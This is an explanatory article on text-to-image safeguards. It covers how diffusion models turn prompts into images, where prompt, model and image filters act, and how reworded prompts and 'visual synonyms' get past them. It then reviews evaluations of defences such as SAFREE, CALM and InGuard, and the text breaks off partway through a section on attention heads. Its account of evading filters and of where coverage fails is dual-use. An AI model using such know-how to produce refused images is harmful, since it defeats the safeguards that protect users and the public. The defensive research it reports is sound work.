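# Why reworded prompts can still produce a blocked image, and how safeguards are tested against them

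## How a prompt becomes an image, and where it is checked

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. The organisations that release generators generally do not want them to produce certain images, typically sexual or violent ones, and safeguards exist to stop them.

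A user can get past these safeguards with a substitute prompt, which produces an image of a refused concept without naming it. The new wording may be close to the original in the model's representation of text. It may also be far from the original as text and resemble the refused concept only in the generated image, in which case it is a visual synonym of the concept. People who build safeguards therefore care about coverage, the share of unsafe meanings that a safeguard reaches, including meanings it was never fitted on. Because a filter could achieve perfect coverage by blocking every prompt, they also care about selectivity, which is how far the safeguard leaves harmless meanings alone.

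Both depend on where the safeguard sits between the prompt and the picture. The prompt "a red car" will do to show the route.

### From words to embeddings

Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) worked out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the model into a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and an autoencoder whose second half turns the result into pixels.

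The text encoder comes first. It cuts "a red car" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. Such a list, whether it represents a text or an image, is an embedding. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe the training. It used 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a single vector (512 numbers, in the version they used) and the other does the same for a caption. Training then raises the cosine similarity of pairs that belong together and lowers that of mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

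cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

This kind of training never compares captions with each other. Two captions get similar embeddings because they fit similar pictures, so "a red car" should land near "a scarlet hatchback" although the phrases share only the word "a". A concept's semantic neighbourhood is the set of concepts whose embeddings lie close to its own. The generator relies on these neighbourhoods but a list of forbidden words does not, which is part of why a reworded prompt can still produce a blocked image.

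The generator also uses more than a single vector summarizing the prompt. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the text encoder outputs a table with one row for each token, and the later stages use all the rows. A safeguard that compares prompts using only one vector for each therefore has less information about the prompt than the model it protects.

### From noise to a picture

The method of drawing by removing noise owes its present form largely to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their training procedure takes a picture x₀ and spoils it with random noise ε, more heavily the higher the step number t:

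xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and their settings imply that the multiplier on the original picture is about 0.006 by the last step, so almost none of it survives. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise.

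To draw a new picture, the program runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, lets the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜ z

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, z is the fresh noise, and αₜ and σₜ are constants fixed in advance for each step (ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to step t). Later samplers need far fewer steps. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran each of the five generators they tested for 50 steps. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different picture on every run, so a test that generates only one picture per prompt can miss what another run would produce.

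Removing noise from full-size images is slow. According to Rombach and colleagues, producing 50,000 samples with a strong model of the time took about five days on one A100 graphics processor. To save time, their method uses an encoder to compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and does all the noise removal on that grid. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. An image filter has no ordinary picture to examine until the decoder runs.

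So far nothing has told the network to draw a car. The text enters through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into several layers of the noise-removing network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The learned matrix W_Q produces the queries Q from the features of the half-finished image, one vector for each position in the grid. The learned matrices W_K and W_V produce the keys K and values V from the text's token embeddings, one key and one value for each token. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

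At a position where a car door is forming, the scaled scores for "a", "red" and "car" might be 0, 1 and 2 (invented numbers, with other tokens left out). The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the position receives a mixture of the three value vectors, with about two thirds of the weight on "car". The same calculation runs for every position at every step.

A token affects the picture only through its keys and values, so two different wordings that produce similar keys and values will affect the picture in similar ways.

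A second mechanism strengthens that push. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with a condition, such as a class label or a text, and without it, by randomly dropping the condition during training. When drawing, the program makes both predictions and combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image or latent, c is the condition and w is the guidance strength. The formula can be rearranged as the prediction without text plus (1 + w) times the change that adding the text makes to it. Kim and Qi use this form, with a single scale in place of 1 + w. Li and colleagues set the scale to 7.5 for four of their five generators, which turns a difference of 0.1 between the two predictions into 0.75.

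The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that stronger guidance brings samples closer to the guidance information but makes them less diverse. Guidance also matters to people who build safeguards, because it multiplies whatever the embedding contributes. If a prompt only hints at a car, guidance amplifies that hint by the same factor as it would an explicit mention.

The newest generators mostly follow this outline but use different parts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, which Li and colleagues tested, use a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It replaces the older U-Net, which shrinks its input and expands it again. Both generators still compute one prediction with the text and one without it.

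### Three places for a check

A safeguard can act on the prompt before the model generates an image, on the model itself, or on the finished image. Papers group these methods under slightly different names, but they cover the same three places. *SafeGuider* (2025), for example, calls text and image filters external defences and changes to the model internal ones.

A prompt filter runs before the generator, which saves compute when it refuses a request but means it has to judge an image that doesn't exist yet. The simplest filters look for listed words, while others are classifiers that score the whole text. Some use the text encoder's output, called the embedding, instead of the words. Latent Guard looks for harmful concepts in a learned representation built on the embedding, and GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the embedding back into ordinary language for inspection.

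The second place for a safeguard is the model. Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. To erase cars, a developer could retrain the noise-removing network so that, given the text "car", it predicts the noise that the original network would predict for "road". Kim and Qi distinguish this kind of retraining from direct edits, which compute new weights in one calculation, mostly for the matrices W_K and W_V through which the text enters cross-attention. Other developers retrain the text encoder. Other methods leave all the weights unchanged and steer each run, for instance by altering the guidance to point away from unwanted content.

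Erasure and steering do not depend on a separate filter, which is an advantage for a model whose weights anyone can download, but how much they cover depends on how the developer specifies the concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises both kinds of method for reducing safety, which has many aspects, to one text embedding. If that is right, such a method starts from one point in the semantic neighbourhood, and only testing can show how much of the rest it covers.

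Developers can also filter the training data and retrain the model, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) notes that retraining can be expensive, may leave some harmful content in place, and could make the model worse at other things.

Li and colleagues run a detector during image generation. Guidance already computes the network's response with and without the prompt, so they take the difference between the two after updates 5, 10 and 15 of 50. They summarise each difference with simple averages and feed the results to a linear classifier. For each generator and concept, they fitted the classifier on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, with no crafted prompts among them. A run that scores too high stops after update 15, which cut generation time on the stopped runs by more than 60%.

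When every method was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, this detector caught an average of 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. The three prompt filters in the comparison scored below 43%. One of them, a plain text classifier, scored 24.95% on all five generators because its verdict does not depend on the generator. The team that built the detector also ran the comparison, so the exact margins deserve some caution. The gap is still large enough to suggest that much of the evidence that an image is unsafe appears only after generation has begun.

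The last place to check is the finished image. The great advantage of filtering here is that the prompt's wording no longer matters, because the same image gets the same result whatever prompt produced it. However, the filter runs only after the generator has done all its work, and it can only be as good as its criteria for what an unsafe image looks like.

### The image filter of the first Stable Diffusion

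Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with a filter of this last kind. The filter is now mainly of historical interest, but it is simple enough to understand completely. It came without documentation. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) therefore worked out how it operates from the public code of version 1.4.

When the generator has drawn the red car, the filter passes the picture through CLIP's image encoder and obtains an embedding v. It then computes the cosine similarity between v and 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇. Each stored vector is the CLIP text embedding of one sensitive concept, and each has its own threshold tᵢ. The filter blacks out the picture if

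cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i.

A picture can be meaningfully compared with text only because CLIP was trained to place images near the captions that fit them. The release contained the 17 vectors but not the words they encode. Three more vectors represented what Rando and colleagues call "special care" concepts. If a picture came close to one of these, the filter lowered the 17 thresholds, which made it stricter.

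Each stored vector and its threshold define a cone around that vector. The filter blacks out any picture whose embedding falls inside one of the 17 cones and passes all others. Widening a cone blocks more pictures near the concept, including more harmless ones. Hessel and colleagues generally observed cosine similarities between images and captions from roughly 0 to 0.4 in their version of CLIP, and 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. If the filter's version behaves similarly, even a picture that fits a concept well is at a wide angle to the stored vector, and the threshold has to separate safe from unsafe pictures within a narrow range of values.

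### The two conditions on a substitute prompt

Getting past a filter is easy if the picture does not matter. Suppose that a service refuses cars and that the target image, the picture a substitute prompt is meant to reproduce, shows a red car at the kerb. "A bowl of cherries" passes every check and produces cherries. "A red car" describes the target exactly and goes no further than the prompt filter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, accordingly define a targeted attack by two requirements, and a substitute prompt has to meet both at once:

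1. Evasion: the prompt and its picture pass the checks that would have stopped the original prompt.
2. Fidelity: the picture stays close to the target image.

Zhang and colleagues count an image as "close" if the refused concept appears in it. A stricter standard requires the image to match a particular picture, including its composition and colours. A prompt can meet the first standard without meeting the stricter one.

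How much passing the check conflicts with producing the target image depends on where the check happens. A prompt filter checks only the text, so a prompt can differ from the blocked wording and still produce an image close to the target. For example, "a scarlet hatchback" would get past a filter that blocks only the word "car". An image filter checks the picture itself, and a picture that moves away from what the filter recognises will often move away from the target too. A model with the concept erased has no separate check to pass, so the two conditions are nearly the same, because the safeguard has failed as soon as the concept reappears.

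Since 2024, with some forerunners in 2023, researchers have published methods that automate the search for such prompts.

Three scores recur in the tests of safeguards. Each relies on a further network and inherits that network's errors.

- **Attack success rate** is the share of test prompts whose image a detector marks as showing the refused concept, so a lower rate means a stronger safeguard. (The "erasure success rate" of Kim and Qi counts the same thing on crafted prompts, and despite its name lower is better there as well.)
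- **CLIP score** measures how well an image matches a text. Hessel and colleagues define it as 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the embedding of the text and v that of the image; the factor 2.5 stretches the usual values over the range from 0 to 1.
- **FID**, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how far apart two sets of images are, and lower is better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as d² = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½), where m and C are the mean and covariance of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the generated images, and m_w and C_w are those for real ones.

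## Analyses of the text space: what lies near an unsafe concept

Some safeguards leave the generator's weights alone and edit the prompt's embedding before the generator uses it. To build one, a developer has to describe the unsafe part of the text space in advance, usually by listing words for the unwanted concepts. The developer then computes one direction or a small set of directions from the list and applies it to every prompt. This works well if unsafe meanings lie close together and harmless ones lie elsewhere. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured whether they do and found that a small set of directions misses many unsafe meanings, while a larger set damages harmless meanings nearby.

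### How a safeguard removes a concept from an embedding

The finding bears most directly on SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. The developer lists words for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings become the columns of a matrix C. All the combinations of these columns together form a subspace, which is the equivalent of a line or a plane through the origin in ordinary space. The matrix

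P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any embedding e onto that subspace. The remainder, e − Pe, is the part of the embedding at right angles to the unwanted concept.

SAFREE applies this to individual tokens. For each token in the prompt, it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token increases this distance, the token was bringing the prompt closer to the unwanted concept. SAFREE flags the token when the distance is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. It replaces the flagged token's embedding with the part outside the subspace, then projects the result so that it stays within the range of the prompt's embeddings. Another component controls how many drawing steps use the edited text, and a third weakens some image features during drawing.

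Yoon and colleagues reported that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate fell from 0.831 to 0.114 on Ring-A-Bell, a published set of crafted test prompts, and from 0.957 to 0.585 on MMA-Diffusion, a harder set. Images generated from ordinary captions matched them almost as well as before.

A small example with invented numbers shows how projection affects neighbouring meanings. Suppose a service refuses to draw cars, embeddings have only three entries, and the embedding of "car" is (1, 0, 0). Let "hatchback" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "garage" be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "car". Projecting out the direction (1, 0, 0) sets the first entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), so each word keeps 0.8 of its length. The fraction of length removed depends only on the angle to the removed direction, which is the same for both words. Projection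 therefore weakens them equally, even though a picture of a hatchback shows a car and a picture of an empty garage does not.

The developer could remove (0, 1, 0) as well, which would leave nothing of "hatchback". The word "bus", which the service allows, might lie at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). It too has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "car". The first removal shortens it to 0.8 and the second to 0.64, because "bus" has a component along the direction that set "hatchback" apart. "Garage" loses nothing more. Each extra direction that a developer removes to widen coverage weakens every harmless meaning that has a component along it. How much harm this does depends on where real words lie.

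### Seven categories and their words

Park and colleagues worked mainly with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which represents each term as a vector of 768 numbers. They used seven categories that are standard in this research: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. A language model wrote 30 terms for each category. It also wrote lists of harmless terms, some on general subjects such as food and animals, and others on "safety-adjacent" subjects, which are close to an unsafe category. The safety-adjacent subjects were combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife.

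To fit a subspace to a list, Park and colleagues put the embeddings side by side in a matrix and took its k leading singular vectors. These are the k perpendicular directions that together capture as much as possible of the embeddings' squared length, and k is the rank of the subspace. If U is the matrix of those directions, the coverage of a term with embedding e is

cov(e; U) = ‖Uᵀe‖² / ‖e‖²

In the toy example, removing the first direction eliminates 0.36 of "hatchback", and removing both eliminates all of it, along with 0.59 of "bus".

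### Coverage: do unsafe meanings share a subspace?

Before pooling categories, it makes sense to check that a single category has a stable subspace at all. Park and colleagues drew two samples of words from the same category, fitted a subspace to each and compared them by their principal angles. To find these angles, take one direction from each subspace so that the pair is as close together as possible, and record the angle between them. Then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to those already used, until there are k angles. With U and V as the two sets of directions, the formula is

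θⱼ = arccos σⱼ(UᵀV)

where σⱼ is the j-th singular value. A floor and a ramp that rises from it at 30 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 30 degrees, because they meet along a line. Averaging the squared cosines gives an overlap score, which is 0.875 for the floor and the ramp. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/768 for random ones in this encoder.

With samples of 5, 10 and 20 words, the average overlap within an unsafe category was 0.342, 0.563 and 0.646, so the fitted subspace depends heavily on which words were sampled. Harmless categories had similar overlaps of 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728, which suggests that short word lists give unstable results in general, not only for unsafe categories. Park and colleagues describe the two 20-word samples as having no words in common, but a list of 30 words is too short for that. If the samples shared words, the true overlap would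 be lower than 0.646.

The second comparison was between categories. Pooling makes sense if unsafe categories such as hate and violence share some compact component. To see how much related categories overlap, Park and colleagues compared groups of dog breeds, sorted much as a kennel club sorts them. The dog groups had an average overlap of 0.076. Unsafe categories had 0.028, close to the 0.021 of unrelated harmless categories. Chance alone would give about 0.01 at these ranks.

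This supports the claim that unsafe categories are not one family. However, Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average embedding before fitting these subspaces, so the test would have missed any direction that all seven averages share. SAFREE does not subtract averages, so it could still use such a direction.

A more direct test is to leave a category out. Park and colleagues fitted a pooled subspace to six categories and measured how well it covered the seventh. They divided this by the coverage of the six that they had used for fitting, which gives the held-out transfer ratio for category c:

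HTRₖ(c) = Cov(words of c; U₋c) / Cov(words of the other six; U₋c)

Here U₋c is the rank-k subspace fitted without c, and Cov is the average coverage over a list. In a hypothetical case where coverage was 80% for the six known categories and 40% for the missing one, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio near 1 would mean the developer could leave a category off the list and still be protected against it. The measured ratios stayed far below 1, and raising the rank did not bring them up to 1.

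Some of that gap would appear with any new words, even ones from the six known categories. The denominator measures coverage of the words used to fit the subspace, and a subspace always covers those words best. Holding back some words from the known categories and measuring their coverage would show how much of the gap comes from the change of category. Even so, a developer who fits a subspace to a word list can't count on it to cover a category that the list omits.

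### Selectivity: what else lies in those directions?

The obvious response to poor coverage is to remove more directions. To estimate how many it would take, Park and colleagues used the effective rank. If σⱼ are the singular values of a list's embedding matrix, then

pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

A list whose variation spreads evenly over four directions has an effective rank of 4. If 97% of the variation lay along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, the effective rank would be about 1.2.

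The effective rank was around 22 for the individual categories and 187.47 for the pooled set, too high for a few directions to represent the unsafe words. But the length of the lists limits these values. After subtracting the average, 30 embeddings span at most 29 directions and 210 span at most 209. Both values are near their ceilings, so longer lists would probably have given larger numbers, and a varied list of harmless words might score as high. The two values are also hard to reconcile, because under the published formula the pooled value can be at most the sum of the seven categories' effective ranks, plus six for the differences between the category averages, or about 160. The finding that unsafe words point in many directions is more reliable than the exact figure.

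Removing many directions is harmless if nothing else lies along them. To test whether anything does, Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which divides the embedding space with a single flat boundary, to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out of training. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms and 27.0% of safety-adjacent ones.

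They then projected a pooled unsafe subspace out of all the embeddings and rescaled each one to its original length. For each term, they recorded the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings and the share of its ten nearest neighbours that it kept, giving closer neighbours more weight. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general harmless terms. Raising the subspace's rank did more damage to the safety-adjacent terms and eventually began to affect the general ones. The order was the same with two other text encoders, T5 and a larger version of CLIP.

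The 27.0% comes from a boundary trained without difficult harmless examples, so the embedding may still contain the information needed to tell a boxing match from an assault. *SafeGuider* found that whole prompts of different kinds form distinct clusters in the embedding of the final token, even though some of its harmless prompts contained sensitive-sounding words. Its unsafe prompts came from crafting methods with recognisable styles, which may have made the clusters easier to separate.

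Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba provide better evidence in *InGuard*. They trained a small non-linear classifier on the averaged token embeddings of five recent generators. The training examples included harmless prompts close to the boundary, such as one describing a round blue robot animal that resembles a protected cartoon character but is not that character. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the generator. The test set includes harmless prompts both near the boundary and far from it, so these rates aren't directly comparable with 27.0%. They still suggest that much of the trouble comes from using one fixed subspace rather than from the embeddings themselves.

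### The trade-off in generated images

Distances between words matter to a developer only if they affect the images. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how images change when a safeguard combines the keywords from all its categories of unsafe content. The safeguard was SLD, which steers the noise prediction away from a list of unsafe keywords at each step of image generation. On sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images 67.2% of the time without protection. SLD cut this to 3.2% when it used only the keywords for sexual content, but only to 48.8% when it used the keywords for all categories.

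Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions for different categories partly cancelling when SLD combines them. Steering away from hate alone even raised the rate on sexual prompts to 72.4%, above that of the unprotected model. Combining categories weakened protection much less for violent prompts, where the rate was 6.2% with the matching keywords, 13.6% with the full list, and 52.8% without protection.

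Their remedy, CASG, picks the single category that best fits the prompt and applies the safeguard for that category alone. With SLD, it chooses again at every drawing step, and it lowered the harmful rate on one benchmark from 25.2% to 9.8%. It helped SAFREE less, lowering the rate on the same benchmark from 41.5% to 37.5%. When Park and colleagues tested SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, adding CASG raised the attack success rate from 0.278 to 0.722. Limiting a safeguard to one category can evidently make it remove too little, especially from crafted prompts, whose category may be hard to identify.

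Comparisons across many safeguards point to the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *SPOT* (2026), methods that reduced unsafe output more also tended to shift the images for harmless prompts further from those of the unprotected generator, on every dataset compared. *OVERT* (2025) tested image models with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones and reported that the trade-off was strong. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) connects the effect to the text space. Among several methods that make the text side of a generator safer, those that distorted distances between embeddings more also produced images that matched their prompts less well. These are correlations, and a well-designed method can do better than the trend.

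*InGuard* contains an example of such an improvement. SAFREE either replaces a token's embedding or leaves it alone, so a tiny difference in score can decide between full removal and none. Wang, Li and colleagues replaced this switch with a gradual blend of the original embedding p and the projected one p̂:

p̃ = (1 − γ)p + γp̂

The weight γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the token's score passes the threshold. The modified version also removes only the concepts that belong to the risk categories its classifier predicts. On five current generators, SAFREE turned between 21.4% and 58.2% of originally unsafe images into safe ones, compared with 29.9% to 67.6% for the modified version. The modified version also altered fewer harmless images on every generator. On FLUX.2, for instance, the share altered fell from 10.0% to 4.9%. Even on the generator where it worked best, about a third of the unsafe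 images remained unsafe.

### Correcting towards a matched harmless meaning

Park and colleagues propose a different way to edit the text, called CALM. It uses pairs of terms, one unsafe and one harmless but close in meaning, instead of a list of unsafe words. A language model wrote 30 pairs for each of the seven categories. The pairs provide a direction to move the text in as well as something to move it away from.

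CALM first decides whether a prompt needs any correction. If x is the prompt's embedding, u the unsafe member of a pair and b the harmless one, the margin for that pair is

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe member. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score that mostly reflects the largest ones. It keeps up to three categories with positive scores and leaves the prompt unchanged if there are none.

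For each category that it keeps, CALM averages the differences û − b̂ over the pairs, where the hats mean that each embedding has been rescaled to length 1. Rescaling the average gives a direction q that points from the harmless side to the unsafe side. CALM corrects a token with embedding h only if

q · h + 0.05‖h‖ > 0

If a token does not lie slightly on the harmless side, CALM moves it there by the shortest route. With a single category, the new embedding is h − (q · h + 0.05‖h‖)q.

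The vehicle example shows how this differs from projection. If "hatchback" and "garage" are the only pair, their difference is (0, 0.8, −0.8), so q is about (0, 0.71, −0.71). The first entry, which both words share with "car", cancels out. The prompt "hatchback" has a margin of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and CALM moves it to about (0.6, 0.36, 0.44). "Garage" has a margin of −0.64 and "bus" about −0.13, so CALM leaves their embeddings unchanged.

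The word "car" is equally similar to both members of the pair, so its margin is exactly 0 and CALM would leave it unchanged. The developer would need another pair to cover it. Matched pairs make the edit more selective, but coverage still depends on having suitable pairs.

CALM also acts during the first 30% of the drawing steps. It compares the noise the network predicts for a category's unsafe terms with the noise it predicts for their harmless counterparts. When the prompt's guidance points towards the unsafe terms, CALM subtracts that component, up to a limit. The whole procedure raised the time per image from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

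On that model, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 0.797 to 0.076. SAFREE reached 0.278 in the same test, although a version of SAFREE with an added correction during drawing tied with CALM at 0.076. CALM's lead was clearer on MMA-Diffusion, where it reached 0.182 and the next best method 0.414. Park and colleagues also ran Ring-A-Bell on newer generators, with these attack success rates:

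| Generator | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.797 | 0.278 | 0.076 |
| SDXL | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.241 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.734 | 0.722 | 0.430 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.392 | 0.278 | 0.165 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.620 | 0.329 | 0.190 |

CALM did best on all five, but the results on FLUX.1 are weak. SAFREE had almost no effect there, and with CALM more than four in ten prompts still produced the refused content. Park and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and do not claim that the method is safe on every architecture.

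All these rates come from a nudity detector, so they don't cover the other six categories. To cover those, Park and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge images from 379 prompts. The average share of unsafe results across the seven categories fell from 0.378 without protection to 0.159 with CALM. CALM also ranked first under a second judge model, but only narrowly ahead of a strengthened version of SLD.

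Tests with parts of CALM switched off suggest why it works, though each used only 30 prompts. Projecting out a single pooled subspace left an attack success rate of 0.456, compared with 0.067 for full CALM. Removing the text correction raised CALM's rate to 0.289, while removing the correction during drawing raised it to 0.100, so the text correction contributed more. Applying all seven categories to every prompt gave the same 0.067 as choosing up to three. This suggests that the matched pairs matter more for blocking than the choice of categories. Choosing categories did help preserve harmless terms when Park and colleagues measured the embeddings directly.

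The exact wording of the pairs seems to matter little. Keeping only a quarter of them made no clear difference to the attack success rate, and sets of pairs written by two other language models worked about as well as the original.

The evidence on selectivity is weaker. On captions of everyday photographs, FID rose from 24.53 to 24.68 and the match between image and text barely fell. But most of these captions are far from any unsafe category, so they hardly test the cases that motivated the method. For harmless prompts near the boundary, Park and colleagues show example images in which CALM keeps the requested content, but they don't report how often it does so.

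Park and colleagues acknowledge that prompts optimised against a safeguard remain harder to stop, particularly when an attacker can see the pairs and thresholds. They also note that the pairs and the judge models may carry cultural biases about what is unsafe. They therefore recommend using CALM as one of several safeguards.

### What text embeddings cannot show about images

None of the five geometric tests generated an image. They measured one vector per term, whereas the generator receives a vector for every token and starts from random noise. A term can lie on the unsafe side of a boundary and still produce a harmless picture, or lie on the safe side and produce an unsafe one.

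*InGuard* shows how much unsafe output depends on the generator. Its test set contains prompts derived from real photographs, and Wang, Li and colleagues gave the same sexual prompts to all five models. A judge model flagged Qwen-Image's output for 51.7% of these prompts and HunyuanImage's for 76.9%. Both generators use the same main text encoder, although HunyuanImage adds a second one. The shared encoder's text space therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

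Visual synonyms are harder for this kind of analysis. *AEGIS* (2026) defines them partly as prompts whose text embedding is closer to a harmless comparison prompt than to the explicit wording, by at least a set margin. The image still moves towards the refused concept as the generator removes noise. A subspace fitted to explicit words may cover such a prompt poorly, leaving projection little to remove. CALM's first step could also find no positive margin and leave the prompt unchanged.

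Wang, Li and colleagues accept that correcting the text cannot guarantee a safe image, so their full system adds a detector that examines an estimate of the finished picture at or shortly before the halfway point of generation. With the prompt classifier, text correction and detector combined, 97.9% to 98.8% of all requests ended without an unsafe image, compared with 44% to 57% when the same generators ran without protection.

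## Tracing how different wordings converge on one picture

A visual synonym resembles the refused concept only once the picture takes shape, so finding the resemblance means looking inside the generator. In *AEGIS* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues traced how Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes such prompts and built a safeguard on what they found. An unrelated concept-erasure method from February 2026 has the same name.

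### A condition on the text and a condition on the picture

The definition compares three prompts. The explicit prompt e names the refused concept, the control b is harmless, and s is the candidate synonym. With E for the text embedding and x₀ for the finished picture, s has to meet this condition on the text:

cos(E(s), E(b)) − cos(E(s), E(e)) ≥ δ

The margin δ is a positive number. The picture x₀(s) also has to move away from x₀(b) and towards x₀(e).

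Suppose a service refuses to draw trains. The prompt "a silver caterpillar with lit windows crossing a viaduct" doesn't mention a train, and its wording is close to that of a control prompt, "a silver caterpillar with bright spots crossing a branch". If its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the control and 0.3 with "a train", the difference is 0.5, so the prompt meets the text condition for any margin up to 0.5. A generator may still draw a train, because few other things have lit windows and cross viaducts.

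The definition states the text condition exactly but gives no distance measure or threshold for the picture condition. A language model produced the test prompts by rewording existing unsafe ones, and Huang and colleagues don't report checking each prompt against the text margin. Some prompts may therefore be closer to the refused concept, as text, than the definition allows.

### Late convergence

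To follow a prompt through the generator, Huang and colleagues chose a reference prompt r for each refused concept. It describes the concept plainly, as "a photo of a train" would. They ran the generator on the reference and on the prompt under study, c, and recorded the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes on. For layer l and step t, they computed

S(l, t) = cos(h(l, t, c), h(l, t, r))

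where h stands for the activations. They did this for harmless prompts, for visual synonyms, and for explicit prompts from I2P, a published collection of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. They then rescaled the results so that harmless prompts scored 0 and explicit ones scored 1 at every step.

Early in the run, the visual synonyms stayed close to the harmless prompts, but at intermediate steps they moved away from them and towards the explicit ones. Huang and colleagues call this delayed convergence.

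Other work suggests that much of a picture's content is settled early. *CAST* (2026) estimated the finished picture at every step in three recent generators and measured how well it matched the prompt. The match rose steeply and began to level off after 11% to 21% of the run. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found a coarse composition at the first step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, although style could still change later.

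Different features of a picture also settle at different times. *Critical windows* (2024) added noise to pictures of cars and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to remove it. A certain amount of noise changed a car's colour but not its size or the background, which changed only with more noise. This suggests that the generator sets size and background before colour. A visual synonym that resembles the refused concept mainly in colour or texture could therefore converge later than one that shares its layout.

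Li and colleagues' detector is harder to reconcile with late convergence. Using only step 5 of 50, it caught 88.4% of prompts for nudity and 85.2% of those for violence while flagging 5% of harmless prompts. However, none of their test sets is described as a set of visual synonyms. Also, Huang and colleagues tracked overall similarity to one reference, whereas a trained classifier can pick up a signal too faint to change that similarity. Both findings could be correct, but if visual synonyms do converge late, a detector that decides at step 15 might miss some of them. Running such a detector on visual synonyms would show whether it does.

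### Finding the attention heads

Each attention layer runs several copies of its calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The layer multiplies each head's result by an output matrix and adds up the products, so its output is a sum of contributions, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M. Researchers can therefore compare one head's contribution with the same head's contribution under the reference prompt.

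Huang and colleagues used a sparse regression, the logistic lasso, to pick out the heads that matter. It predicts the probability p that a prompt is unsafe from all its similarity scores at once, and training minimises

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ Σ |η|

Here y is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and each η is the weight on one similarity score. The last term adds a penalty for each nonzero weight, so the regression keeps a score only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

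The researchers trained the regression first on whole layers, using 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts for each concept. For visual synonyms, the largest weights fell on deep cross-attention layers. When they trained it on explicit prompts instead, strong weights appeared in early layers. They then kept the top 5% of layers and ran a second regression on the heads inside them. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total weight.

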